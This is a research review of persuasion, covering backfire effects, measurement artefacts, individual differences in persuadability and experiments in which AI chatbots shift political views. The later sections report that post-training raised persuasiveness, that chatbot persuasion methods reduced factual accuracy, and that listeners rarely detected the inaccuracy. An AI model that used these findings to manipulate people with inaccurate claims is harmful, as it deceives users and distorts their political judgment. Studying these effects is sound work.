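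| Official mask guidance, September 2021 | +1.5 | None clear |
| Information on boosters and a winter surge, late 2022 | more than +8 | None clear |

*Selected results from Baxter-King and colleagues. The mask results show the change in support for the policy that the health authorities recommended.*

In October 2020, shortly before a presidential election, participants read about a vaccine that might soon become available through fast-track approval. About two-thirds of the control group said they were likely to get it. Adding Donald Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9.2 percentage points. Adding the endorsement of Anthony Fauci, a senior government expert on infectious diseases, raised it by 5.5 points. When the message named both men, Fauci's endorsement cancelled out the drop caused by Trump's.

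The April 2021 experiment included only people who were still unvaccinated. Endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama put both Democrats and Republicans off getting vaccinated. The researchers were surprised to see this among Democrats. They suggest that Democrats who had held out for so long may have felt little loyalty to the party, or taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

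The estimates are imprecise. The −9.7 for Biden has a standard error of 3.6, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −3 to −17. The researchers measured what people said they would do rather than what they did, and they did not register their analyses in advance. Some of the information had almost no effect on anyone, but unlike Trump's endorsement, the information did not drive the parties apart.

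### Facts and cues about who is speaking

These results suggest that people respond differently to facts about a vaccine than to a politician's endorsement of it. A fact about how well a booster works gives Democrats and Republicans the same reason to want one. An endorsement is a cue, a shortcut people use to judge something without examining it, and those who distrust the politician may count it against the vaccine. A Democrat who suspected Trump of rushing out a vaccine to win an election could have taken his endorsement as evidence that the vaccine was unsafe. Some backfire may therefore come from ordinary inference rather than reactance, since people can reason this way without feeling angry or pressured.

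However, facts and cues are hard to tell apart. The mask guidance experiments added three words, "Following CDC recommendations", to one of the answer options. The phrase mentions the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention but gives no argument, yet it moved both parties alike. Fauci's endorsement was also a cue. Trust in the source seems to matter more than whether a message mentions a source.

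An experiment in Kazakhstan fits this explanation. In *Authority endorsements backfire and social norms fail to increase vaccination intent*, Karpa, Pisareva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,420 parents whether they had vaccinated their children against measles, mumps and rubella or planned to. Among parents who saw no endorsement, 76% said yes. Endorsements from the president, the country's highest Muslim cleric and its chief sanitary doctor each lowered that share by 6 to 7 percentage points.

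Karpa and colleagues blame low trust in institutions and lingering resentment of compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. During the pandemic, an earlier experiment in Kazakhstan found that a religious endorsement reduced vaccine hesitancy by 7.4 points. But the newer result is fragile. It disappeared in the full sample, which also included people without children under 18. The newer study also compared all three endorsements with the same control group, so if that group happened to contain parents who were unusually keen on vaccination, all three would seem to backfire. The same caution applies to the April 2021 endorsements in the American study.

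Naming an authority often makes a message more persuasive. *Assessing WHO’s influence* describes an experiment in Canada, Japan and the United States in late 2020, in which endorsements from the World Health Organization made people willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine sooner. Endorsements from the CDC, Oxford University and the Gates Foundation had similar effects.

A persuader can usually avoid this kind of backfire by leaving out any name the audience distrusts. Someone who wanted to divide the public could instead link a polarising politician to a cause that most people would otherwise have accepted.

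### How false backfire arises

Some apparent backfire is only measurement error. People do not give the same answer every time, especially on subjects they have hardly thought about. Suppose nobody's belief changes, but each answer on a scale from 0 to 10 misses the person's true position by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference between a person's two answers then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1, and about 17% of people will give a second answer at least 2 points higher than their first. If the standard deviation of each answer is only 0.5, about 0.2% will.

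Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, found this pattern in real data. In two experiments with 388 and 532 people, participants rated 21 false claims, such as that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat. Only one group then read corrections, and both groups rated the claims again three weeks later.

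In the first experiment, belief in a claim rose by at least 2 points among an average of 12.7% of the people who had read its correction, compared with 24.0% of the people who had read no correction. Without the control group, the first figure would look like backfire in about one person in eight. The second experiment showed the same pattern, and in both experiments, belief in every claim rose at least as often without a correction as with one.

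Apparent backfire was most common for the claims that people rated least consistently. The correlation between a claim's reliability (how well people's first and second ratings agreed) and its rate of apparent backfire was −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Contrary to the usual theory, claims that people considered important were no more likely to backfire. Swire-Thompson and colleagues had also reviewed 31 earlier studies. Half of the measures in those studies relied on a single question, but these measures accounted for 81% of the reported backfire effects. Averaging answers to several questions cancels out some of the random error.

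A related problem is regression to the mean. People who happen to give an unusually low answer the first time tend to give a higher one the next time, and unusually high answers tend to fall. If researchers select the people who seemed most sceptical of a myth and then show them a correction, some will appear to believe the myth more afterwards only because their first answers understated their belief.

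Testing many subgroups can make a message seem to backfire by chance, even when the study has a control group. If a message has no effect on anyone and researchers test it in 20 separate subgroups, the chance that at least one shows a significant effect in the wrong direction is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that backfire driven by people's worldviews has appeared only in subgroups, and not consistently in the same ones. Backfire in a subgroup is more believable when researchers name the subgroup in advance, as Bail and colleagues did, and when other researchers replicate the result.

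### When 11% of attempts go backward

In a study by Martin Naunov and colleagues, described in Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?*, more than 400 people wrote arguments about immigration, climate and transgender rights, with a reward for persuading someone who disagreed. More than 3,000 others rated their own views from 0 to 10, read a randomly chosen argument against their position and rated their views again. About 30% of the attempts succeeded, and in about 11% the reader moved the other way. Some of these changes may be drift in people's ratings rather than effects of the arguments.

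The researchers also asked 500 people to rate their views twice without reading an argument. They concluded that the 11% was indistinguishable from measurement error, so it doesn't show that one attempt in nine backfired. The calculation below shows how the 11% could be measurement error, using invented figures for the people who read nothing.

| | Towards the argument | No change | Away from it |
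| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read an argument | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Read nothing (invented figures) | 14% | 76% | 10% |
| Difference | +16 | −17 | +1 |

On these figures, reading an argument raised the share of people who moved away from it by only 1 percentage point. Subtracting the control group's changes also reduces the apparent success rate, from 30% to 16%. People in the control group moved towards the argument's position more often than away from it because everyone in the study started on the opposite side, and such people tend to move back towards the middle through regression to the mean.

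The subtraction gives a net figure, so it cannot rule out backfire in a few individuals. An argument might push away some readers who would otherwise have kept their views, while preventing a similar number from moving away on their own.

### When supporters fall from 100%

Ceiling effects can make a message seem to discourage its strongest supporters. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and asked people how likely they were to vote before and after the conversation. Among Mark Carney's supporters in Canada who talked to a pro-Carney chatbot, those who had started below 100% became more likely to vote, by an average of 5.44 points. Those who had started at 100%, and so could not go higher, became less likely to vote, by an average of 1.23 points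 (95% confidence interval for the change: −2.29 to −0.17).

The fall among the most committed voters may not be backfire, because their ratings had no room to rise. If nine out of ten such voters answer 100% again and one, less careful with the slider, answers 88%, their average falls by 1.2 points even though all ten are as determined as before. The fall in ratings is statistically significant, but some fall is almost bound to happen in a group that starts at the top of the scale, so the significance test doesn't show that the chatbot caused it. The 5.44-point rise is doubtful evidence of the chatbot's effect for a similar reason, since people who first gave an unusually low answer would tend to give a higher one anyway.

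Comparing randomly assigned groups solves the problem because both groups face the same ceiling. In the American experiment, Trump supporters who started at 100% ended 0.80 points higher after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot than after talking to a pro-Harris one. Harris supporters who started at 100% ended 0.53 points higher with the pro-Harris chatbot than with the pro-Trump one. Neither comparison includes a neutral conversation, so the differences may have arisen because the friendly chatbot encouraged people or because the rival one discouraged them.

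In the standard version of the Canadian experiment, the same comparison among Carney supporters gave a difference of 0.45 points in favour of the pro-Carney chatbot. The confidence interval ran from −1.75 to 2.65, so the chatbot may have made these supporters slightly more likely to vote, slightly less likely, or made no difference.

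## How much people differ in persuadability

Supporters and opponents of a policy usually shift their views in the same direction when they see the same evidence, but these group averages don't show how much individuals differ. Although experiments that give each person either the message or nothing can't fully measure those differences, they can set limits on their size and identify some traits associated with larger shifts.

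### What an experiment leaves open

As a formula, a person's individual effect is:

individual effect = Y₁ − Y₀

Here Y₁ is the rating someone would give after getting the message, and Y₀ is the rating the same person would give without it. Each participant reveals only one of the two. The average effect is still easy to estimate, because the average of a difference equals the difference between the averages. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is harder:

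variance of effects = variance of Y₁ + variance of Y₀ − 2 × covariance of Y₁ and Y₀

The message group supplies the first term and the control group the second. The covariance depends on whether the people who would give high ratings without the message would also give high ratings with it. Calculating the covariance requires both ratings from the same person, so recruiting more people doesn't help.

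The covariance is limited because a correlation must lie between −1 and 1. The standard deviation of the individual effects must therefore lie between the difference and the sum of the two groups' standard deviations. Galanter, Carone and colleagues (2022), in *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?*, apply this to trials of depression treatments, but the rule holds for any experiment with two groups. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points in the control group and 27 in the message group, the standard deviation of the effects could be anywhere from 2 to 52 points.

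An invented example shows both extremes. In the control group, half the people answer 27 and the other half answer 77. In the message group, half answer 32 and the other half answer 86.

| | Without the message | With it (version A) | Effect (A) | With it (version B) | Effect (B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of people | 27 | 32 | +5 | 86 | +59 |
| The other half | 77 | 86 | +9 | 32 | −45 |

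In version A everybody moves modestly towards the message, while in version B the message converts its opponents and drives away its supporters. The average effect is 7 points in both versions, and researchers would see identical answers.

Hardly anyone would believe version B, because it requires people to swap places. Most people who like a policy without hearing an argument for it would probably still like it after hearing one. Even under this reasonable assumption, the effect of the argument could vary widely from person to person. If the correlation between people's ratings with and without the argument is 0.9, the effects still have a standard deviation of about 12 points, well above the average effect of 7. The standard deviation falls to about 4 points only when the correlation reaches 0.99.

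Ratings taken before the message narrow the range more reliably. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) applies the same kind of limits to the variation that remains after researchers account for what they know about each person. If first ratings predict final ones so well that the remaining standard deviations in the two groups are only 9 and 12 points, the remaining variation in effects has a standard deviation between 3 and 21 points. *Sharp bounds on the variance in randomized experiments* (2014) uses the whole spread of answers in each group instead of only the standard deviations. Pairing the highest answers in one group with the highest in the other gives the smallest possible variation, and pairing the highest with the lowest gives the largest.

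Equal standard deviations in the two groups do not show that everyone responded alike, and Galanter and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for drawing that conclusion about depression treatments. If the standard deviation is 25 points in each group, the standard deviation of the effects could be as low as 0 or as high as 50. Unequal standard deviations do prove that effects vary. If ratings are less spread out in the message group, the message must tend to raise ratings more among people who would have given lower ratings without it. This may only be a ceiling effect, because people whose ratings are already high have little room to move up.

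### When the answer is yes or no

The same problem arises when researchers count supporters. Suppose 40% of people support a policy without a message and 45% support it with one. Some people would support the policy either way, some in neither case, some only with the message, and some only without it. Very different mixtures of these four groups could produce the same result.

| Kind of person | Nobody moves away | As many as possible move away |
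| --- | --- | --- |
| Says yes either way | 40% | 0% |
| Says yes only with the message | 5% | 45% |
| Says yes only without the message | 0% | 40% |
| Says no either way | 55% | 15% |

Support is 40% without the message and 45% with it in both columns. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a general rule that the largest possible share of people who switch from yes to no is the share who say yes without the message or the share who say no with it, whichever is smaller. Here those shares are 40% and 55%, so at most 40% of people could switch this way.

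Knowing more about people can lower this limit. Suppose half the public belongs to a party in which the message raises support from 75% to 80%, and the other half to a party in which it raises support from 5% to 10%. The message can have moved at most 20% of the first party from yes to no, because only 20% say no after it. It can have moved at most 5% of the second party from yes to no, because only 5% would have said yes without it. The limit for the whole public therefore drops from 40% to 12.5%, the average of the two.

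Splitting the results by party can also reveal backfire that the overall figures hide. If support instead falls from 75% to 70% in the first party and rises from 5% to 20% in the second, overall support still rises from 40% to 45%, but at least 5% of the first party, or 2.5% of the public, must have moved away from support. Kallus proves that the exact share who moved away can't be determined except in special cases, such as when everyone of a given type would answer the same way without the message.

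### What researchers can estimate

Subgroup effects are the simplest way to study differences between people. They account for one part of the total variation:

variance of effects = variance between subgroup averages + average variance within subgroups

An experiment can estimate how much the average effect differs between groups, but it can only set limits on how much effects differ among people within a group. If one half of the public gains 5 points on average and the other half gains 9, the standard deviation of effects across all individuals must be at least 2 points. It could be much larger if people within each half differ.

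Detecting a difference between two equal-sized subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If the difference is half as large as the average effect, it takes 16 times as many. Most persuasion experiments are only big enough to measure the overall effect well, so when they show no difference between men and women, or old and young, the sample may have been too small to detect one.

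A causal forest is a machine-learning method that automates the search for subgroups. It builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data. Each tree splits people by recorded traits, such as being over or under 40, choosing the splits where the message's effect seems to differ most. It then estimates the effect in each resulting group, usually from people whose answers weren't used to choose the splits, so that chance patterns aren't mistaken for real ones. Averaging across the trees gives a predicted effect for every participant.

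Each of these predictions is an average for people with similar records, not an individual effect, so it misses differences among those people, as an ordinary subgroup average does. The predictions can also vary by chance, so a careful researcher checks on new data whether people with higher predicted effects do respond more.

Researchers can also estimate how much average effects vary between messages. Each experiment's result differs a little from the true effect by chance. In a random-effects meta-analysis, a standard way of pooling experiments, researchers estimate how much spread chance would produce and treat the rest as real differences between messages. But this only measures differences in average effects, and people may differ a great deal in their response to each message.

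### Fifty-nine advertising experiments

The largest study of this kind took place during the 2016 American presidential election. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 campaign advertisements on about 34,000 people, in 59 experiments run in 29 weeks between March and November. The experiments had almost the same design throughout. Each time, a nationally representative sample watched one or two current campaign advertisements or, in the control group, a car insurance advertisement. Participants then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they intended to vote.

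Coppock and colleagues found that political advertisements had similar average effects whether they were attacks or positive, in swing states and safe ones, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents. They found little sign of the large, offsetting effects that many political scientists had suspected lay behind small averages. Those political scientists thought that an advertisement that moved Democrats might repel Republicans, for example, or that attacks might work only early in a campaign.

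| | Candidate rating (1 to 5) | Vote intention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average effect | 0.05 | 0.7 pp |
| Standard deviation across experiments | 0.07 | 2 pp |
| Test that all experiments have the same effect | p = 0.09 | p = 0.07 |
| Standard deviation across subgroups | 0.15 | 2 pp |
| Test that all subgroups have the same effect | p = 0.0002 | p = 0.096 |

*Results from Coppock and colleagues, with one corrected figure. Subgroups combine party with living in a swing state or not.*

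Each p value is the probability of seeing at least this much spread if the true effects were all equal. By the usual threshold of 0.05, three of the four tests are consistent with equal effects and one firmly rejects them. The article originally gave the last p value as 0.96, which would have been strong support for uniformity. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects it to 0.0961, fixes seven other errors, and says that none of them changes a conclusion. The count of three out of four does stay the same, but all four p values are now below 0.10, so the evidence for uniform effects is weaker than the article made it seem.

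The variation is small in absolute terms but large compared with the average. If the true effects on voting follow a bell curve with an average of 0.7 points and a standard deviation of 2, about 36% of the advertisements lost votes for their side, and one in 40 gained it more than 4.6 points. These figures are rough, because the average effect on voting is hard to distinguish from zero. Even so, they show that a typical advertisement does not have huge effects that cancel out across parties.

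One result suggested that party mattered. Advertisements for the Democratic side moved Democrats' vote intentions 2.7 points in the intended direction, while Republican advertisements moved them 2.3 points in the direction opposite to the one intended. That backfire could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects probably isn't. Republicans showed no such pattern.

The researchers kept the surveys short to save money, so they did not measure personality, interest in politics or how much people enjoy thinking hard. They also tested the effect of just one more advertisement in a campaign that had already aired hundreds of thousands. When almost nobody changes their mind, persuadable people are hard to tell apart from everyone else. Conversations with AI shift opinion much further, so differences between people could be larger and easier to detect.

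### A thousand studies of how to word a message

Other research finds far more inconsistency. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) covers 1,149 studies that compared two ways of presenting a message, with 280,591 participants in total. The studies tested 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story, whether to use humour, and whether to describe a strong threat or a weak one.

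The better option's advantage was usually small, with a median correlation of 0.10 across the 30 choices, or about 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Two very persuasive messages can also differ this little, so a small advantage doesn't mean that the messages failed to persuade.

O'Keefe and Hoeken also calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included results in both directions. Strong threats were more persuasive than weak ones by 0.10 on average, but the interval ran from −0.40 to 0.55. Telling people they were free to refuse was one of the more dependable techniques, with an average of 0.18 and an interval from −0.01 to 0.35. The two choices with intervals entirely above zero were giving more evidence and briefly confusing people before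 making a sales pitch.

The results didn't become more consistent when researchers specified the audience or the setting. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 93 averages for particular conditions, such as messages in print, and 90 of the prediction intervals still included effects in both directions. When they specified two conditions at once, 211 of 214 intervals did. However, only half of the 30 choices had enough studies to examine even one condition, and the conditions were limited to those that earlier reviewers had recorded.

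These wide intervals may seem to contradict the advertising experiments partly because the 1,149 studies differed in topic, participants, measures and quality, while Coppock and colleagues kept nearly everything the same. Some of the apparent variation in persuasion may therefore come from differences in research methods. The rest could come from differences between audiences, topics or particular wordings, and the review cannot separate them. It gives a persuader little reason to trust general rules about which style works on whom.

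### The case that people move in parallel

In a draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) proposes more broadly that when people from opposing groups get the same persuasive information, they move in the same direction and by about the same amount. Plotted on a graph, the two groups' opinions form parallel lines that are far apart. The book draws on 23 survey experiments, some new and some reanalysed or repeated.

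The strong form of the thesis is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, which Coppock says is easy to disprove. The weak form is that information doesn't move one group towards the position it supports and another away from it, and Coppock found no exception to this in the book's experiments. Neither form covers group cues, such as learning which party supports a bill, because these can push the two parties' supporters apart.

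In one experiment, Coppock and two collaborators recruited an online sample of 860 people and a group of 518 policy professionals. They showed some members of each group a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax of 14.5%, then asked everyone to rate a flat tax from 1 to 7.

| Sample | Effect on Republicans | Effect on Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
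| Online | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| Policy professionals | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Coppock counts this as persuasion in parallel because all four effects are positive and qualitatively similar. But in the online sample, Republicans moved twice as far as Democrats, and with standard errors of 0.20 and 0.15, that difference is unlikely to be chance. Republicans already liked the idea more, so the article widened the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points. The article also identified its author as a Republican, so part of the difference may come from readers responding to the author's party.

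In *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a written discussion among five political scientists, John Sides asked whether movement still counts as parallel if one party moves two or three times as far as the other. Unequal movement can bring groups together or drive them further apart, and these outcomes have very different political consequences.

Coppock's book offers the partial answer that opinions may shift equally while survey answers shift unequally, because surveys measure opinion only crudely. Suppose a message moves everyone's underlying opinion by a fifth of a standard deviation. In a group where half the people say yes, support rises to about 58%. In a group where 10% say yes, it rises to only 14%, because fewer people are close to changing their answer. The same reasoning could also work against the thesis, since equal shifts in survey answers may hide unequal shifts in opinion.

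Sides and Eunji Kim thought that excluding group cues leaves out much of real politics, where most messages make clear who is on which side. Jamie Druckman replied that content can matter even with such cues, but asked how common general messages are now that campaigns increasingly target particular audiences. Druckman also pointed out that the book does not test whether people's ability and motivation to think about a message change its effect.

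Diana Mutz questioned the book's optimism about consensus, because groups that move equally in the same direction stay just as far apart. Andrew Little added that everyone in the experiments saw the same information. People who see different information in daily life could drift apart even if they would all respond to it in the same way. Little also suggested that motivated reasoning, the tendency to reason towards a preferred conclusion, is more likely to weaken the effect of information than to reverse it. Sides and Little thought Coppock's side had largely won the argument about backfire.

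### Do similar groups mean similar people?

The experiments best support the thesis as a claim about groups, but both projects sometimes extend it to individuals. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the effectiveness of advertisements "does not vary greatly from person to person". According to the summary of the published *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), "most everyone updates in the direction of information, at least a little bit". Similar averages across groups do not establish either statement.

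Suppose half the public is persuadable and moves 6 points, while the other half doesn't move. If 60% of one party and 40% of the other are persuadable, the party averages are 3.6 and 2.4 points. The parties differ by only 1.2 points, even though persuadable and unpersuadable people differ by 6. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 54,000 participants if ratings had a standard deviation of 25 and researchers had not collected ratings beforehand. If persuadable people were spread evenly across the parties, the party averages would be the same.

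Researchers might be able to detect a small group of persuadable people from the spread of answers. If a message moves one person in ten by 30 points and the rest not at all, the average effect is 3 points and the individual effects have a standard deviation of 9. If ratings in the control group have a standard deviation of 25, those in the message group would have a standard deviation of about 26.6, as long as the people who move are scattered evenly across the scale. An experiment with 1,000 people in each group would have only about an even chance of detecting that increase. If it did, researchers would learn that effects varied, but not who had moved.

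Similar average responses across groups are still some evidence that individuals differ little in persuadability. Researchers have compared people by party, age, education, race, sex and initial opinion, and the averages usually move in the same direction by broadly similar amounts. Any hidden trait that made a large difference would have to be nearly unrelated to all of these. That is unlikely for a trait like political knowledge, which is correlated with education, but more plausible for a passing mood, a relevant personal experience, or a habit of deferring to whoever spoke last. The group comparisons therefore make some explanations of individual differences less likely, but they don't show that the differences are small.

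### Is there a persuadable type?

Psychologists have long wondered whether some people are easier to persuade than others, whatever the subject. Janis and Hovland (1959), in *An Overview of Persuasibility Research*, distinguished this general tendency from tendencies tied to a topic, a kind of argument, a speaker or a setting. For example, someone may accept almost any claim from a doctor but resist the same claims from a politician. If general persuadability exists, it should help predict people's responses to every kind of message.

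A study with only one conversation per person cannot test whether some people are more persuadable in general. Suppose general persuadability has a standard deviation of 3 points, while a person's change on any one subject also includes unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 10 points. Persuadability then accounts for only 8% of the variance in how far people move in a single conversation. Averaging each person's changes over 20 unrelated subjects would raise this to 64%. For a good test, researchers would need to try to persuade the same people about many subjects, leave other subjects alone for comparison, and check whether those who moved most on one set of subjects also moved most on another.

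*Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design with a very simple kind of influence. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. The researchers ran two experiments with 113 and 430 people, each with five sessions over 33 days. They collected 108,600 judgments of whether statements were true, enough to estimate the effect of repetition for each person.

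The effect of repetition on belief ranged from almost nothing to large, and people who were strongly affected in one session tended to be strongly affected in others, which is good evidence of a lasting difference between people. Nobody showed a stable tendency to believe repeated statements less, which fits the finding that backfire is rare. But repetition involves no argument, so people who are easily swayed by familiarity may not respond the same way to reasons.

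Questionnaires give weaker evidence about how people differ in their response to arguments. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer puzzles and then discuss some of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. In three of the experiments, participants also filled in a questionnaire on how easily they are persuaded. When the three were pooled, people who scored one standard deviation higher were persuaded about 4 points more. The link was similar in size in each experiment but clearly larger than chance in only one, probably because the others were too small. People who dislike effortful thinking were the easiest to persuade. Everyone in these experiments received advice, so some of those who changed their answers might have done so without it, after thinking again.

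Personality tests have had only limited success in predicting who is persuadable. *A Persuadable Type?* (2023) exposed 1,199 Americans to information that clashed with their views on the environment or the economy, and found that personality "matters partly". *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* tested an 11-question scale on which people rate how stable their own attitudes are. Their scores were consistent over five weeks and predicted how much their attitudes actually changed on several topics. But someone whose views rarely drift might still respond to a good argument.

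In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a claim after each message from an AI persuader. A clustering program divided 84 of them into 44 whose ratings barely changed and 40 whose ratings shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back. This doesn't establish that some types of people are resistant and others persuadable, because the program would also have divided a smooth range of responses into two groups, and each person had only one conversation. Those whose ratings barely changed may just have been discussing something they had already thought through.

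## Whom AI conversations move, and by how much

Conversations with AI often move opinion by around 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, far more than campaign advertisements do. Several large experiments report that some groups respond more than others. Nearly all of this evidence comes from paid volunteers who rated their opinions right after a single conversation.

### How large the effects are

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position the researchers had chosen. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points. GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message.

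In their election experiments, Lin and colleagues also asked people to rate their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 (entirely for one) to 100 (entirely for the other). They compared people randomly assigned to chatbots supporting opposing candidates. A similar experiment in Massachusetts concerned a ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs.

| Vote | Gap between people who heard opposite sides |
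| --- | --- |
| United States, Harris or Trump | 2.9 |
| Canada, Carney or Poilievre | 10.0 |
| Poland, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 9.9 |
| Massachusetts, people without extreme views on psychedelics | 22.7 |

*Points on a 0 to 100 scale, from Lin and colleagues.*

These gaps are between people who heard opposing sides, so they are not comparable with the 11.8 points for GPT-4o, which is the gap between people who heard one side and people who heard neither. If the two Canadian chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people only about 5 points compared with a neutral chat.

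Lin and colleagues describe the effects they measured as larger than those of typical video advertisements. In the American experiment, the share of people intending to vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot than after one with the pro-Trump chatbot. If each chatbot accounted for half of that gap, its effect was about 1.5 points, roughly twice the average effect that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found for advertisements in 2016.

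The American effect may have been smaller because people had firmer opinions of Harris and Trump. A model based mainly on people's initial ratings explained 94% of the variance in their final ratings in the United States, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. Few voters had thought much about psychedelics, which would explain the very large gap in Massachusetts. But the chatbots' instructions also differed between experiments, so familiarity is only a plausible explanation.

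### Facts, true and false

Larger models tend to be more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, can matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had post-trained them differently.

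Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made two freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one went from about 6 points to about 9, which put it level with an older version of the much larger GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Someone who wants to persuade people therefore doesn't need the largest model, since a small one with the right extra training can do nearly as well.

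Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. Giving the model information about the listener added less than half a point.

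Across the different instructions, chatbots that made more checkable claims persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned instructions at random but not the number of claims. Lin and colleagues have firmer evidence. When they told chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Facts clearly helped the chatbots persuade, though some of the drop may have come from the ban making them vague or awkward.

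Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In their 2026 study with debaters, listeners were poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. People can therefore be misled by what looks like evidence, without any obvious pressure to set off reactance.

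### AI against human persuaders

The study with debaters compared AI with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy questions. Those in the skilled groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Persuader | Average effect (pp) |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
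| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

*Effects compared with a neutral chat, from Hackenburg and colleagues. The canvassers took part in a separate experiment.*

None of the human persuaders clearly beat AI. The best individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. During the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them how the AI had been instructed and what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They did 1.0 point better after the coaching, but this could be chance.

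The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers made it wait and write as briefly as a debater. Without those limits, it replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits, its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes from delivering so much information so quickly. The number of claims fits the results well but is probably not the whole explanation. At 0.3 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. Later claims may add less than earlier ones. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, but still fewer than five. They persuaded people as well as an AI that made 12, so something else in their conversations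 must have made up the difference.

AI's lead is also recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. Its search ended in May 2025 and covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

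The results behind that average varied a good deal, and about 76% of the variance came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that AI's true advantage had a standard deviation of about 0.1 from study to study, or nearly 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 25. That is enough variation for AI to be at a disadvantage in some settings.

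Hölbling and colleagues tested whether variation between studies could be explained by the model, the topic, or whether people held a conversation or read a single message. No factor explained it alone, but together they appeared to explain 82% of it, with conversations favouring AI. Chance patterns can easily look real in an analysis with this many factors and only 12 results. The analysis also ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 ones, which is hard to believe. Variation between studies also doesn't show how much individuals differ.

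### Who changed their minds

In the study with debaters, 48% of the people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI. The other 52% didn't switch, although many may have moved part of the way. Some of those who switched would have done so after a neutral chat too, so a fairer measure is the comparison with human persuaders, whose listeners were subject to the same drift. Between 24% and 34% of those listeners switched, depending on the type of persuader, and AI's overall lead was 16.5 percentage points.

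Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether 14 traits of the listener changed AI's persuasive advantage over humans, and found that two did. The advantage was 8.7 points among people who started with relatively low agreement and 3.7 points among those with relatively high agreement. It was also larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

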